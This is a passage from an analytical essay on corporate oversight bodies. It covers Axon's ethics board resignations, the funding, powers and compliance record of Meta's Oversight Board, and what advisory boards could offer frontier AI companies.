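The resignations probably helped stop the drones, but they also removed most of the people who knew enough to object the next time. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognize about 7,000 people on watch lists. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said. Sentinel Colorado reported that Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. Axon had kept its 2019 promise for six years, but it alone decided when the reasons for that promise no longer applied. The company now consults an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

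### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, has much stronger protections. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it select the other early members. A separate trust holds the Board's money and oversees the company that runs its operations. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid in. The trustees may not remove members for how they decide cases.

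Users can ask the Board to review Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board's ruling on the post is binding unless following it would break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations but does not have to adopt them, as Tolomia explains in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026).

Meta's compliance looks high, depending on how one counts. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and puts 74 percent of them in a favorable category that includes work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says Meta "implemented" about 75 percent, which probably overstates what it has done.

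The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by status:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

These figures are probably less favorable than the Board's overall record, since Meta had answered 326 recommendations by then and had presumably finished with many of the others. Some recommendations had clear effects. Following the Board's guidance, Meta told more users when it had removed their content after a government complaint, and the notification rate rose over a year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

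A percentage also counts a minor change to a notice the same as a major reform. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish data on how well its election safeguards worked. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still published only activity counts, such as the number of accounts it had removed (Oversight Board (2026)). By then Meta had wrongly removed American protest accounts shortly before the midterms and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election.

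Meta has left the Board out of some of its largest decisions. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its American fact-checking program with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* notes that Meta did not consult the Board. Later that year Meta asked the Board only which factors might justify excluding a country from an expansion of Community Notes abroad.

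In March 2026 the Board answered that question and also warned that the notes could not adequately replace professional fact-checking outside the United States. Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries that September (Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*). According to Engadget, Meta said it would start publishing notes and move away from fact-checkers there once it was confident in the system. Meta could still exclude countries where the Board sees a serious danger, but it has not dropped its larger plan.

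The Board's future was uncertain in early 2026. Meta had cut the Board's funding, referred fewer cases and warned that the money might stop after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. In May, Meta agreed to add enough money to the trust to keep the Board running through 2028 and promised to keep referring difficult cases (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts the payment at $13 million.

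### Why a trust and a charter did not give the Board more power

The Oversight Board's charter, which is separate from Meta's corporate charter, sets out which cases the Board may hear and can be changed only with Meta's agreement. It gives the Board no shares, no vote for directors and no say in what the directors do. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but it cannot order Meta to rewrite the software that removed the post or to keep its fact-checkers. Those choices stay with Meta's executives and directors, and ultimately with Mark Zuckerberg, who has enough votes to replace the directors.

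The trust protects the Board's existing money but doesn't guarantee more. Suppose a board costs $20 million a year. At a steady 5 percent return, it would need a $400 million endowment to last indefinitely, whereas $13 million would fund it for less than eight months. A board that depends on periodic top-ups can criticize the company this year without losing its budget, but it has to consider how that criticism might affect the next funding negotiation.

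Independent funding still had some value. Five months after the top-up, the Board's co-chairs accused Meta of "recurring enforcement failures" in elections. In June, the Board had also questioned the fairness of Meta's process for banning accounts, which Meta had only recently let it review (MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026)).

A board's binding power also matters less when it covers only decisions with little financial effect on the company. Losing a case about one post barely affects Meta. Halting an AI model could cost its developer months of sales, which is why the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to stop a release is much more unusual. If a company lets outsiders overrule it only on minor matters, their past success is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute with a lot of money at stake.

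### When companies followed advice

Axon's decision on face recognition is the clearest success among these cases, partly because the question was narrow. The board could study whether face matching on body cameras was reliable enough and give an answer that Axon would have to accept or reject. Google's council had a list of broad topics, so Google could have agreed with much of its advice without changing any product. But a company that writes a narrow question can leave out the most important issue, as Meta did when it asked where to expand Community Notes without asking whether it should.

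Axon's advisers still had influence after they left because they had published their findings. Journalists covering the Edmonton trial could ask what had changed since 2019, and Friedman could call on Axon to release its new evaluations. The nine who resigned thought the public reports were also useful to lawmakers and to Axon's competitors. Advisers who have signed a strict confidentiality agreement can resign, but they may be unable to explain why.

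Advisers with their own budget can check what the company tells them. The DeepMind Health reviewers' 2018 report, for example, included an assessment of Streams by an outside firm, Hu-tech. Without a budget, the reviewers would have had to rely on DeepMind to fund such assessments or on evidence the company supplied.

Even good advice may fail if the company can ignore it without consequences. Axon sells to public agencies, which answer to city councils and voters, so it could have lost customers if it had gone ahead with the drones after nine well-known experts resigned. But mass resignation is a poor routine tool because members can use it only once.

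A frontier AI company could make its advisers' advice harder to reject, without giving them a veto, by promising to publish it before each major launch along with its reasons for rejecting any of it. If advisers warned that a model might help someone attack a power grid, the company could still release the model. But a listed company would then have to reconcile the warning with what it had told investors about its safety tests, and regulators and injured people could cite the warning later. METR's staff at Anthropic already have some freedom to publish, since the company can require only narrow redactions in their reports.

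Advisory boards have several advantages over trustees. They are easier to set up: Google created its council with a blog post, while Anthropic needed special stock, a trust contract and a year's search for trustees. Legal responsibility stays clear, because the directors make the decision and cannot claim that somebody else did. Specialists who would never accept a director's legal duties may agree to advise on one product. Advisers also do less damage when they are wrong. If Axon's board had wrongly opposed the small drone trial, Axon could have gone ahead anyway, but Unilever spent years in disputes with an independent board it could not easily remove.
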